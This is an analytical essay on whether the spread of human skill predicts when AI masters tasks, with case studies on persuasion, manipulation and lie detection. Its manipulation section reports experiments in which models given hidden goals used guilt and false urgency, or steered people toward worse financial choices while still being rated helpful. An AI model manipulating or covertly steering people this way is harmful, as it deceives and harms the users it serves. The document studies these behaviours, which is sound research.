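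Now that one general model does many tasks, the total computing power used to train it can't explain why it is good at one task and bad at another, because the same training run produced all of its abilities. But model size does seem to matter more for some tasks than for others. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers judged how well 41 language models performed more than 6,000 kinds of job task. Large models beat small ones mainly on short tasks, while newer models beat older ones by about the same amount on tasks of every length.

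Research effort is the hardest predictor to isolate, because developers put money into tasks they expect AI to master soon. Effort may therefore predict early success without causing it. Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, add that building a practice environment for AI is a fixed cost, so it pays only for tasks that people do on a large scale.

Humanoid robots are an unusual case in which effort is high and data are scarce. Investors have put nearly $12 billion into them in 2026, more than double the record set in 2025 (Lichtenberg, 2026). Some of the money pays people to wear goggles and gloves that record their movements, but eight hours of this work yield only eight hours of recordings, so the data accumulate slowly.

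If household robots remain poor after several more years of such spending, that would show that effort alone is not enough. Fast progress would be harder to interpret, because the money also buys data. Expert forecasts differ widely. In March 2025, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that the problem was a few years from a solution. Six months later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

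### Why skill spread may track the other predictors

Schools teach mathematics with written exercises, answer keys and exams. AI can train on the exercises and use the answer keys for feedback, and the exam marks show how much students differ. Children learn to walk without any of these. Skills that people teach, write down and score therefore tend to have plenty of data, easy feedback and visible differences in ability. Those differences could predict which skills AI masters early even if they play no part in causing it.

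The age of a skill could have the same effect. Many skills invented in the past few thousand years depend on writing or some other notation, which leaves records. Erdil points out that evolution has had little time to work on these skills, but AI may learn them early because of the records rather than because the brain's algorithm is rough.

Differences in feedback could explain much of the 0.83 rank correlation between skill spread and AI's arrival dates in the ten-task comparison. Eight of the ten tasks are fairly easy for a computer to score. The other two, driving and household chores, came last, and without them the correlation falls to 0.67. Three of the remaining eight are games, in which AI can practise against itself, and those came first. Removing the games too leaves five tasks, with a correlation of −0.3. Five tasks are too few to show that the true relation is negative, but the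 strong overall correlation came mostly from games arriving early and physical work arriving late.

### Holding data constant

A partial correlation estimates how closely two things are related after removing what a third can account for. Write S for skill spread, E for how early AI masters a task, D for data abundance, and r for the ordinary correlation between two of them. Then:

partial correlation of S and E = (r_SE − r_SD × r_DE) / √((1 − r_SD²) × (1 − r_DE²))

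Suppose that the spread of human skill correlates at 0.5 with early AI arrival and at 0.6 with the amount of training data, and that data correlate at 0.7 with early arrival. Controlling for data, the correlation between spread and early arrival is (0.5 − 0.6 × 0.7) / √(0.64 × 0.51), or about 0.14. Spread alone seemed to account for 25 percent of the variation in arrival dates, but it accounts for only 2 percent of the variation that data leave unexplained.

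These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If spread and data correlate at 0.4 instead of 0.6, the partial correlation is 0.34. If they correlate at 0.8, it is −0.14, so a wide spread would predict slightly later mastery among tasks with equally abundant data.

Ten tasks are far too few to estimate a correlation as small as 0.14, because the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −0.58 to 0.74. Detecting a correlation of that size 80 percent of the time would take about 400 independent tasks, and more if success at one task helps AI with others.

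Poor measurement of data would bias the result in favour of the heuristic. Suppose that spread is connected to dates only through data. If spread correlates with data at 0.7 and data correlate with dates at 0.8, spread correlates with dates at 0.56. Controlling for a perfect measure of data reduces that correlation to zero. But if researchers use a rough rating that correlates only 0.8 with the true amount of data, the partial correlation is about 0.32. Spread then seems to matter only because the rating removed too little of the effect of data. Errors in measuring spread, which are common in published measurements, would usually bias the result against the heuristic.

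Even if the partial correlation is low, a forecaster could still use variation in human skill as a rough substitute for the amount of data on a task when that amount is unknown. But this would not be evidence about the brain's algorithms, and it would fail for a skill that varies widely between people but has no records.

### Schaal's index of job tasks

Jacob Schaal of the London School of Economics came closest to putting these predictors side by side. His *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (October 2025) covers more than 19,000 tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what workers do in each occupation. Three language models (OpenAI's o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash) scored each task from 0 to 2 on four factors, with 2 meaning the easiest to automate:

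- Performance variance, or how much output differs between workers in the same profession with equal training and experience.
- Data abundance, or how many digital examples of the task exist.
- Tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people find hard to put into words. Tasks that need little of it score 2.
- The algorithmic gap, or how far the brain has an advantage at the task. Tasks where it has little advantage score 2.

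Schaal averaged the scores across models and factors, then combined the tasks in each occupation, counting core tasks twice. Management, science and technical jobs scored as the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction jobs as the least.

He then compared the factor scores of 681 occupations with earlier measures of automation. The most relevant was a widely used measure by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, which rates whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. Schaal ran a separate regression for each factor, with this measure and eight others as predictors. The coefficient for the language-model measure is how many points higher a factor's score is in an occupation with full exposure than in one with none, if the other eight measures are the same.

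| Factor | Coefficient on language-model exposure |
|---|---|
| Performance variance | 0.18 |
| Tacit knowledge | 0.19 |
| Data abundance | 0.74 |
| Algorithmic gap | 1.06 |

Each factor is the outcome of its own regression, so the coefficient for performance variance doesn't hold data abundance constant. The table therefore doesn't show that data matter about four times as much as skill spread, though a casual reader might think so. To hold data abundance constant, one would have to predict exposure from all four factors at once, which anyone could do with the scores Schaal has published.

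Whether performance variance or data abundance has the larger coefficient also depends on the measure of automation. In the same regressions, an older measure based on AI patents has coefficients, over its full range, of 0.22 for variance and 0.09 for data. A measure of suitability for machine learning has coefficients of −0.66 for variance and 0.51 for data.

Even a better regression on these data wouldn't test the heuristic, because they don't include when AI mastered each task. Eloundou's measure is a set of judgments about which tasks a language model could speed up, and a model can speed up a task without having mastered it. Schaal's figures for performance variance are language models' guesses from a short description of each task, not measurements.

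The instructions probably influenced those guesses. They defined a score of 2 as "most automatable" and described a wide spread as suggesting that evolution has not optimized a task, which may make the task easier to systematize. A model could have given high scores to tasks it predicted AI would do well. The instructions also gave debugging software as an example of abundant data, and writing software documentation as an example of work where the brain has little advantage. Schaal acknowledges that such examples may have anchored the scores. He also built the index from Erdil's theory, so its match with Erdil's forecasts is unsurprising.

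The high coefficient for the algorithmic gap has a similar explanation. The models had to consider whether a person could do the task entirely through a computer, which is close to asking whether a language model could help with it.

The scoring also had problems. Gemini completed only about 60 percent of the tasks, and it rated nearly any job with "technician" in the title as highly exposed. Pharmacy technicians were among the five most exposed occupations, which Schaal thinks may be an error. The other two models' scores correlated well (0.81), but both could be wrong about a job in the same way.

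Two such ratings can seem to agree more than they do because both score physical work low. Tomei and Klein Teeselink had a language model rate how feasible it would be to train AI on 17,951 O*NET tasks through reinforcement learning. They gave a score of zero to the 44 percent of tasks that require a body, which Eloundou's measure also rates low. Across occupations, their index correlates 0.91 with Eloundou's measure, but only 0.38 when those tasks are left out. With a version of Eloundou's measure based on human ratings, the correlation falls from 0.85 to −0.10. Physical tasks could also account for much of the 0.72 correlation between Schaal's index and Eloundou's.

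Maintenance is among the least exposed categories in Schaal's index, but language models performed well on maintenance tasks when Mertens and colleagues tested them. They tested only tasks that language models could help with, which excluded purely physical work. The models' answers were good enough to use without changes in 69.0 percent of cases in installation, maintenance and repair, the highest share of any job family, compared with 49.8 percent in legal work. Both results can be right, since a repairer's paperwork may be easy for AI while the repair is not. A test should therefore compare tasks instead of whole occupations.

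### Tasks on which the predictors disagree

Chess and household chores can't separate the predictors, because chess has a wide spread of human skill, abundant records and instant feedback, while chores have none of these. The useful cases have some of these advantages but not others. The entries below are judgments, which a real test would have to replace with measurements.

| Task | Skill spread | Records | Feedback | Early mastery would favour | Late mastery would favour |
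|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a large company | Wide | Few | Slow and disputed | Spread | Records or feedback |
| Proving that software is correct | Wide | Few | Instant | Spread or feedback | Records |
| Composing music | Wide | Many | Disputed | Spread or records | Feedback |
| Sorting parcels | Narrow | Many | Fast | Records or feedback | Spread |
| Running a power plant from its control room | Narrow | Many, but private | Fast | Records or feedback | Spread |

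Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index helps identify such cases. Musicians and chief executives have high language-model exposure, but their work is hard to train AI on because people disagree about what counts as success and the work is hard to simulate. Power plant operators have low exposure because their work involves little text, but it is easier to train AI on because instruments show the results of each action almost immediately.

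Control-room work is a cleaner test than parcel sorting because it needs no robot hands. If AI learned to sort parcels late, the cause could be a poor gripper rather than a highly optimized human skill. But strict procedures may keep control-room operators' performance similar, in which case evolution would not explain the narrow spread.

Comparing pairs of tasks with similar data, feedback and investment would test the heuristic better than any single result, which could have other causes. For example, safety rules could delay AI in power plants, and heavy investment could speed it up in music. If AI repeatedly mastered the task with the wider spread of human skill before the other task in the pair, differences in data, feedback and investment could not explain the pattern, and the heuristic would gain support. If the order looked random, the spread of human skill would not help predict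 it.

Running a large company is the best single test case for the heuristic, because a wide spread in human skill is the only one of the three factors that favours early mastery. It is also the case where the date of mastery is hardest to establish, because slow and disputed feedback makes it difficult both to train AI to run a company and to tell when AI has become better at it than the median executive.

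## Applying the test to persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is easier to test than the ability to run a company, because an experimenter can ask people what they believe before and after a conversation. Researchers have done this with both human and AI persuaders, so we can compare the spread of human skill with AI's progress.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* quotes the post in which he said this.

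Evolutionary reasoning can support the opposite forecast. People who could talk others into alliances, marriages and a share of the food probably left more children. If so, natural selection has favored skill at persuasion for as long as people have had language, but never skill at mathematics. AI should then surpass people at mathematics and programming long before it surpasses them at persuasion.

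Erdil's argument that good communicators gained little among poor ones applies better to sharing information than to persuasion. A persuader needs only a listener who understands, and can gain even when the listener loses. Selection should therefore have improved both persuasion and resistance to it. Over time, both sides could have become highly skilled while the typical attempt at persuasion still achieved little.

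Forecasters also disagree about how effective persuasion can be. Some argue that cult leaders, politicians and exceptional salespeople each win over only some people, so a system that used each one's methods on the people most open to those methods would outperform them all. Sceptics reply that most famous politicians rose to power only once or twice, in circumstances that happened to suit them. If success depends mainly on the audience and timing, a perfect persuader would do only slightly better than a good one.

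There is also an objection from verifiability. No computer can check whether a reply changed somebody's mind, so AI should learn persuasion slowly.

Heavy selection for persuasiveness and a low ceiling on it both imply that people differ little in the skill. If selection has refined the skill, AI should struggle to reach the human level, but if the ceiling is low, AI should reach that level easily and then stop near it. Erdil's view implies that people differ widely and that AI succeeds early. Distinguishing these three possibilities requires measuring how much human persuaders differ and how AI compares with them.

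### Sales figures and doorstep canvassing

Sales figures suggest that people differ a lot in persuasive skill. *Should Human Capital Development Programs be Mandatory or Voluntary?* describes a firm that assigns incoming calls to its sales agents at random. New agents at the 75th percentile brought in twice as much revenue as those at the 25th. If revenue were normally distributed, its coefficient of variation would be about 49 percent, close to Hunter and colleagues' figure for highly complex jobs.

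But revenue depends on more than persuasion. If one seller contacts 20 percent more customers than another, customers in her territory are 20 percent more likely to buy, and each purchase is worth 20 percent more, she brings in 73 percent more revenue without being any more persuasive. Assigning calls at random gives agents similar customers on average, but agents can still differ in effort and in how well they know the product.

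Luck matters too, especially over short periods. If every agent has a one-in-five chance of making a sale on each call and takes 40 calls, chance alone will give the agent at the 75th percentile about 10 sales and the agent at the 25th about 6. After 400 calls, the figures would be about 85 and 75.

Some of the gap between sellers comes from knowledge that others could learn. *Workplace Knowledge Flows* (2020), a field experiment at a sales firm, found that directing coworkers to share what they knew raised average productivity and made workers' output more equal. The spread heuristic excludes these differences because they come from unequal training.

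A small difference in persuasiveness can also produce a large difference in sales. Suppose customers' inclination to buy follows a bell curve, and only the 2.3 percent who are more than two standard deviations above the average buy. A seller who raises everyone's inclination by only 0.3 standard deviations will sell to 4.5 percent, almost twice as many.

Dewan, Humphreys and Rubenson avoided several of these problems in *The Elements of Political Persuasion*. They worked with a campaign in British Columbia that sent canvassers door to door before a 2009 referendum on the voting system. They randomly assigned canvassers to neighbourhoods and gave them scripts. A few days later, interviewers who did not know what each household had heard asked residents how they would vote. The campaign raised the share intending to vote Yes by about 10 percentage points. Differences between canvassers explained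 only 3 percent of the variance in Yes votes, or 5 percent when the canvassers had an argument to present. Neither figure was statistically significant.

The experiment could easily have missed real differences between canvassers. The campaign planned to visit 2,592 households, but only 478 residents gave usable answers. In Dewan and colleagues' simulations, results this weak were reasonably likely even if canvassers' effects had a standard deviation of nearly 20 points, which is twice the effect of the whole campaign.

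The scripts may also have hidden some of the persuaders' skill. Dewan and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier experiment in São Tomé and Príncipe, where leaders chose their own arguments and their characteristics often predicted up to half of the variation in what discussion groups concluded. Individual persuaders may matter little, or good persuaders may be good because they know what to say. To find out, researchers have to let persuaders choose their own words.

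### Debaters, canvassers and AI

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did this on a much larger scale in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the partner was a person or an AI model. They measured persuasion against a control group that chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

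The study recruited three groups of expert human persuaders. The first came from a four-round tournament in which 1,154 online workers competed across 9,475 conversations, with roughly the top tenth invited to face AI. The second was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policies and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The third group was professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best persuader in each group won £1,000.

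| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best of the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI changed agreement by 13.9 points on average in the first two experiments. The leads in the table come from statistical models that combine the experiments differently, so they don't all equal 13.9 minus the human figure. The AI persuaders were general-purpose models, including versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, instructed to persuade by providing information.

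The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see which of their own conversations had worked, and see what the AI would have written at any point. After two four-hour sessions, they made 54 percent more factual claims per conversation. But their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point (95 percent confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive.

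The fourth experiment tested whether AI could also get people to act. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI by 21.3 pence.

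Most of the persuasion wore off. In September 2026, five to ten months after the first three experiments, 2,782 participants rated the policies again. AI's effect on their ratings had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

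### How much the persuaders differed

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that, after removing chance variation, the standard deviation in persuasiveness within a group is about 0.7 points. Divided by the random laypeople's average of 4.7 points, that gives a coefficient of variation of 15 percent, lower than the 19 percent that Hunter and colleagues found in the simplest jobs. A layperson at the 99th percentile would be only about 1.3 times as persuasive as the median one. The highest of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was 9.9 points, no higher than AI's average.

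The 0.7 figure is less reliable than it looks. It is an average across the groups, which the researchers used for the debaters because the debaters' own estimate was zero. Debaters may still differ in skill. Suppose the results of single conversations vary with a standard deviation of 20 points for reasons unrelated to the persuader. Each debater had about 18 conversations, so chance alone would give their averages a standard deviation of 4.7 points. Each debater would need about 800 conversations before a true standard deviation of 0.7 points accounted for half of the variance in those averages.

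Other results suggest a wider spread among amateurs. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate a 0.09 percent chance that a new persuader at the tournament group's level would beat AI. If persuasiveness in that group is normally distributed with a mean of 7.2 points, the standard deviation must be about 2 points.

The tournament results also give an estimate of the standard deviation among ordinary people. The winners were 2.5 points more persuasive than random laypeople. In a normal distribution, the top tenth averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so if the winners were exactly the top tenth, the standard deviation would be about 1.4 points. It would be larger if many winners weren't really in the top tenth, which is probably the case because each person had so few conversations, and smaller if the winners did better partly because they had more practice and higher pay.

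If the standard deviation were 2 points, a layperson at the 99th percentile would be about twice as persuasive as the median layperson. Even that gap is modest compared with the gaps in chess or competition mathematics.

The choice of unit makes little difference here. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 24 to 34 percent supported it after talking to a human persuader, depending on the persuader's group. The most successful group therefore had about 1.6 times the least successful group's odds of converting an opponent. AI converted 48 percent of opponents, which gives it 1.8 times the odds of the best human group.

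*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) provides a cruder check. In the main experiment, about 350 people took a quiz while a paid human persuader tried to steer their answers, and about 350 others took it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the persuader. People followed Claude 67.5 percent of the time and the human persuaders 59.9 percent. The human group had hundreds of different persuaders and the other group had a single AI model, so results should have varied more in the human group if people differed greatly in persuasiveness. The standard deviations were almost the same, at 19 percentage points with human persuaders and 20 with Claude. This is only a hint that people don't differ greatly in persuasiveness, because quiz takers may have varied more in how they reacted to Claude than in how they reacted to humans.

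Lack of practice doesn't obviously explain the narrow spread either. The canvassers had far more experience than the tournament's best amateurs and did no better. But they had mostly asked for donations, and arguing about policy by text may need different habits.

### A tie at human speed

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI wrote 294 words in under a second. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested AI limited to roughly the debaters' speed and length. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 points and a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

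The researchers think AI is usually more persuasive than humans because it supplies more information. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variance in average persuasiveness.

But volume can't be the whole explanation. The coached debaters' 54 percent increase amounted to only 1.6 extra claims, so they must have made between four and five per conversation. They matched the slowed-down AI with fewer than half as many claims. They may have chosen better claims, or responded better to what the other person had written.

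The tie matters for the spread heuristic because Erdil expects AI to lag at old skills where the brain has a better algorithm. At human speed, AI was as persuasive in these conversations as coached champions and about twice as persuasive as ordinary people, so the best human persuaders had no clear advantage for a better algorithm to explain. When AI could use its full speed, it was more persuasive than both groups. Evolution could have refined human persuasion for a million years without producing anyone who writes 300 words in a second. AI can therefore surpass people early even at a highly optimized skill if it has some other large advantage.

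However, debating in text may have put people at a disadvantage. The debaters wrote about 34 words a minute, whereas people usually speak at around 150. In a spoken debate, they could make their case more than four times as fast, while AI would have to slow down for its listeners. Speech is also the form of persuasion that natural selection could have acted on. The disadvantage may be small, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, but nobody has repeated their contest as a spoken debate.

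### What persuasion adds to the comparison

It is hard to date when AI gained persuasive ability because results vary so much between studies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found almost no average difference between AI and human persuaders (0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09). AI also succeeded much earlier in some narrow settings. In *Machines vs. Humans*, a 2019 field experiment with more than 6,200 customers, chatbots making highly structured sales calls sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When customers learned at the start that they were talking to a machine, purchases fell by more than 79.7 percent.

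For open conversation, late 2024 is a reasonable date for AI passing ordinary people, since Liu and colleagues tested a version of Claude from October of that year. AI had passed the experts by late 2025, when Hackenburg and colleagues began their experiments. They note that early AI systems could not match the rhetoric of the professional debaters they faced, so AI could have overtaken the experts at any time between those debates and the late 2025 experiments.

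With these dates, persuasion fits the heuristic. Its spread is among the narrowest, and AI passed people at it later than at most of the ten tasks compared earlier. Adding it to those tasks raises the rank correlation between spread and AI's arrival from 0.83 to about 0.86 for ordinary people, and from 0.71 to about 0.75 for experts.

The fit is weaker when only language tasks are compared. People differ far more at competition mathematics than at persuasion, yet AI surpassed elite debaters only months after it reached a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad. It passed ordinary persuaders within about a year of passing ordinary programmers. AI therefore succeeded early at this kind of persuasion, even though people differ little at it. This contradicts the prediction that selection would delay AI's success at persuasion until long after it had mastered mathematics.

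Data abundance explains this better, because the internet is full of speeches, advertisements and arguments, and language models learned from them. Verifiability explains it poorly, because general-purpose models beat the experts even though persuasion is expensive to score. A computer can check a mathematical answer for almost nothing, while each conversation in these experiments took about 14 minutes of a participant's time, or £2.80 at the £12 an hour that participants earned, and produced a single noisy score.

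The results also count against a ceiling on persuasion close to the human level. AI was 1.4 times as persuasive as the coached debaters and had more than three times the canvassers' effect on donations. There may be a higher ceiling, since just over half of the people who initially opposed the policy still did not support it after talking to AI.

All of this evidence comes from short conversations between strangers, with little at stake. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants had signed up for online surveys, and their largest decision was what to do with £1. The researchers note that experienced negotiators, salespeople or politicians might be more persuasive than the people they tested, and so might friends or doctors whom the listener already trusts. Liu and colleagues found that Claude became less persuasive over repeated interactions, while human persuaders did not.

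People may also differ much more in their skill at influencing others over years. A 14-minute chat leaves little time for a small advantage to grow, and facts matter more in it than status, loyalty or reputation. Our ancestors persuaded people they knew, face to face, and had to live with them afterwards. If selection improved persuasion, it probably improved that kind most, and these experiments hardly test it.

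### Manipulation

The attitude scores in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments do not separate sound argument from manipulation, which bypasses a person's judgment. Participants were poor at noticing false information, and the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. High persuasiveness could therefore include some skill at misleading people.

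In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tried to study manipulation separately. They ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The researchers gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as getting participants to put more money into a risky fund. In some conversations, they also told the model to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. A control group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to the model.

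In the policy conversations, 30.3 percent of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it had instructions to manipulate, compared with 8.8 percent when it had only the hidden goal. Both versions changed more minds than the cards, but the model did not do significantly better with the instructions than without them. The instructions helped in some of the finance and health tests. Across the experiments, how often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict its success.

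Skill at manipulation is hard to define, let alone measure. Akbulut and colleagues counted every change of belief or behaviour as a success, whether it came from sound reasons or from pressure. In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in India also responded significantly differently from those in the United Kingdom or the United States, so a persuader who seems skilled in one country might seem average in another.

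*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) instead defines manipulation as covertly steering someone toward an objective they don't know about. A financial adviser who tells a client only true things, but selects them to earn a commission, is manipulating the client by that definition. This is less clear under a definition based on bypassing judgment, so the two definitions could rank the same advisers differently.

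AI advisers with a hidden aim can be very effective at steering people toward worse choices. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which advisers built on OpenAI's GPT-4o had a hidden objective. The odds that people chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold. If 20 percent of people would normally have chosen it, that increase would bring the share to between 56 and 67 percent. People still rated the advisers as helpful. According to *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a hidden incentive alone worked nearly as well as explicit psychological strategies.

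None of these results shows how much people differ in their ability to manipulate. Akbulut and colleagues compared AI with cards rather than with human manipulators. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested 1,137 people's reactions to different farewell messages, such as one that makes the user feel guilty for leaving, so it compares tactics rather than the people who use them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) measured individual differences only among the targets. A target who scored one standard deviation higher on a susceptibility scale was 3.9 percentage points more likely to give in to the persuader.

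*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) compared an AI model with human manipulators. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with a human partner and an AI model, not knowing that either was an AI. Both tried to win the volunteer's trust, as romance scammers do, and on the last day each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI model persuaded 46 percent of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18 percent (about four). The human partners had only six hours of training, and the results do not show how much they differed from one another.

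The same research contains one hint that people vary widely in persuasive skill. In interviews, people who had worked in romance scams said that the groups leave the final request for money to their most skilled members. The organizers decide who counts as most skilled, and the practice may partly reflect how much money is at stake.

Measuring the spread directly would require many advisers to pursue the same hidden goal, each with many randomly assigned clients who face only harmless choices. Suppose clients choose the worse option 30 percent of the time on average, and the true standard deviation between advisers is 5 percentage points. Each adviser would need about 84 conversations before real differences accounted for half of the observed variance in advisers' results. With 100 advisers, the experiment would take about 8,400 conversations, slightly fewer than Hackenburg and colleagues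 used to pick their amateurs.

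## Applying the test to deception

Lies are easier to score than manipulation. An experimenter who asks some people to lie and others to tell the truth knows which statements are false, and can count how often listeners judge them correctly. Psychologists have tested tens of thousands of people this way and found that people differ very little in how well they spot lies but a good deal in how honest they seem, so each needs its own forecast. A third part of deception, choosing when to mislead and what to conceal, is easiest to study in games such as poker.

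As with persuasion, selection should have improved both lying and the ability to detect lies, so Erdil's evolutionary reasoning gives no clear ranking of these parts. Any ranking has to come from measured differences between people.

### Spotting lies

In *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), Bond and DePaulo combined experiments in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying, in real time and without special training. On average they were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They recognized 61 percent of truths but only 47 percent of lies. At those rates, people would call 57 percent of statements true when only half are, so they tend to believe others.

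Average accuracy is close to chance, and individuals differ little from that average. Bond and DePaulo (2008) analyzed 247 samples in *Individual Differences in Judging Deception*. After they corrected for chance, the standard deviation in the percentage of lies that people detected was less than one percentage point. If the standard deviation in overall accuracy is as high as one point, a judge at the 99th percentile is right about 56 percent of the time, and their odds of being right are only 1.1 times the median judge's. All ten tasks compared earlier have a wider spread. People differed more in how readily they believed others than in how well they told lies from truths.

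The median experiment in the 2006 review asked each person for only 16 judgments. If all 24,483 people had made 16 judgments with the same 54 percent chance of being right each time, about 130 of them would have got at least 14 right by luck.

The psychologist Maureen O'Sullivan, who searched for exceptional lie detectors, objected that most of these experiments tested students on lies with little at stake. A student lying about a holiday has nothing to fear, and so may show no signs of lying that even a skilled interrogator could notice. She had co-written *A Few Can Catch a Liar*, in which two law-enforcement groups and a select group of clinical psychologists were highly accurate at judging whether people on videotape were lying about their opinions.

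Her objection describes a floor effect. If a statement gives no usable clue, everyone scores about 50 percent on it and the spread in scores disappears, however much people differ in ability. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) supports the premise. It found that people rarely rely on the wrong signs of lying, and that accuracy is low mainly because the signs are weak.

Bond and DePaulo (2008) found that the best judges in their data were no more accurate than chance would make them, which counts against the claim about a gifted few. According to Levine, Daiku and Masip (2022), Bond and DePaulo's 2006 review found accuracy just above chance whatever the stakes and whether or not the judges were experts. The review's result is good evidence against the idea that better experiments would reveal widespread talent, but it can't rule out a very small number of talented people,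 who would barely change an average.

Testing people more than once can show whether they differ consistently in their ability to detect lies. In *The reliability of lie detection performance* (2009), university students took two tests a week apart. Their scores were highly reliable when they judged children's yes-or-no answers about a misdeed, but not when they judged adults' true or invented accounts. So people may differ consistently in how well they detect some kinds of lie. For general skill, if people's true accuracy had a standard deviation of one percentage point, each person would need to make about 2,500 judgments before real differences accounted for half of the variance in scores.

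### AI as a lie detector

The spread heuristic predicts that AI will be late to master a skill on which people differ so little, but software that learns from labelled examples seems to have passed the average person long ago. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2009 program that distinguished sincere from insincere written opinions on abortion and the death penalty with 65 to 70 percent accuracy, using little more than which words appeared.

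*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined results for 3,653 lie-detection programs, which averaged 74.4 percent accuracy when half of the statements were lies. Written statements therefore contain more clues than people normally use, and the task itself does not limit accuracy to the human average of 54 percent.

The comparison is unfair to people, though, because the programs learned from statements already marked as true or false, often on the same topic as the test, while the human judges had no such practice. In Loconte and colleagues' analysis, expected accuracy falls from 81 to 76 percent when researchers test a program on a different dataset. People also do better with a method, reaching about 70 percent when they score statements for features such as sensory detail and 71 percent when they interview in ways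 that make lying mentally harder. Loconte and colleagues suspect that every approach that relies on words has a ceiling of 70 to 75 percent, and they find that large language models have not raised it.

They blame poor data more than weak models. Only 12 percent of the reports they reviewed used statements whose truth the researchers could verify. The internet holds plenty of lies, but few are labelled, so explanations based on data abundance and on verifiability both predict slow progress here too.

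Without specific training, general-purpose models detect deception about as well as untrained people. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, gave four language models 700 statements, including hotel reviews, court testimony and interviews with students who denied cheating. Half were true. Each model judged every statement under each of seven psychological theories of deception, with and without extracts from the research behind the theory, making 39,200 judgments in total.

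| | Correct judgments | Statements called true |
|---|---|---|
| People, in Bond and DePaulo's 2006 review | 54% | 57% |
| Language models, in Markowitz and Levine's test | 54.6% | 58.3% |

The near match is partly a coincidence of averaging, because the share of statements the models called true varied widely with the theory they were given. They called 88.1 percent true under a theory that people assume honesty by default, and 32.2 percent true under one that tells judges to look for checkable details. Their accuracy at telling lies from truths hardly changed, staying between 50.9 and 58.8 percent across all seven theories. The extracts made no difference to accuracy.

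Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate of the four models and also the most likely to judge statements truthful. The others included GPT-4o and Llama 3, both from 2024, so the test may understate what the leading models of late 2026 can do. Among older models, however, *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) found no notable gain in accuracy from using larger ones.

Language models are also poor at detecting deception by other language models. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) describes a test called WOLF, in which language models played a game of hidden identities and judged one another's honesty with about 52 percent accuracy. The figure is rough because the test relied on the speakers' own reports of whether they had lied.

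### Being believed

People differ much more in how hard their lies are to detect than in how well they detect lies. Levine and colleagues cite an estimate from Bond and DePaulo's 2008 article that the standard deviation in detection accuracy is about seven times as large across speakers as across judges.

Levine and colleagues' own data come from 50 people who each answered eight short questions, about half of them falsely, and judged everyone else's answers. Average accuracy had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between judges and 8 between speakers. Each person's average came from about 390 judgments, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2.5 points in both groups. Subtracting the variance due to chance leaves standard deviations of roughly 1.6 points for judges and 7.6 for speakers.

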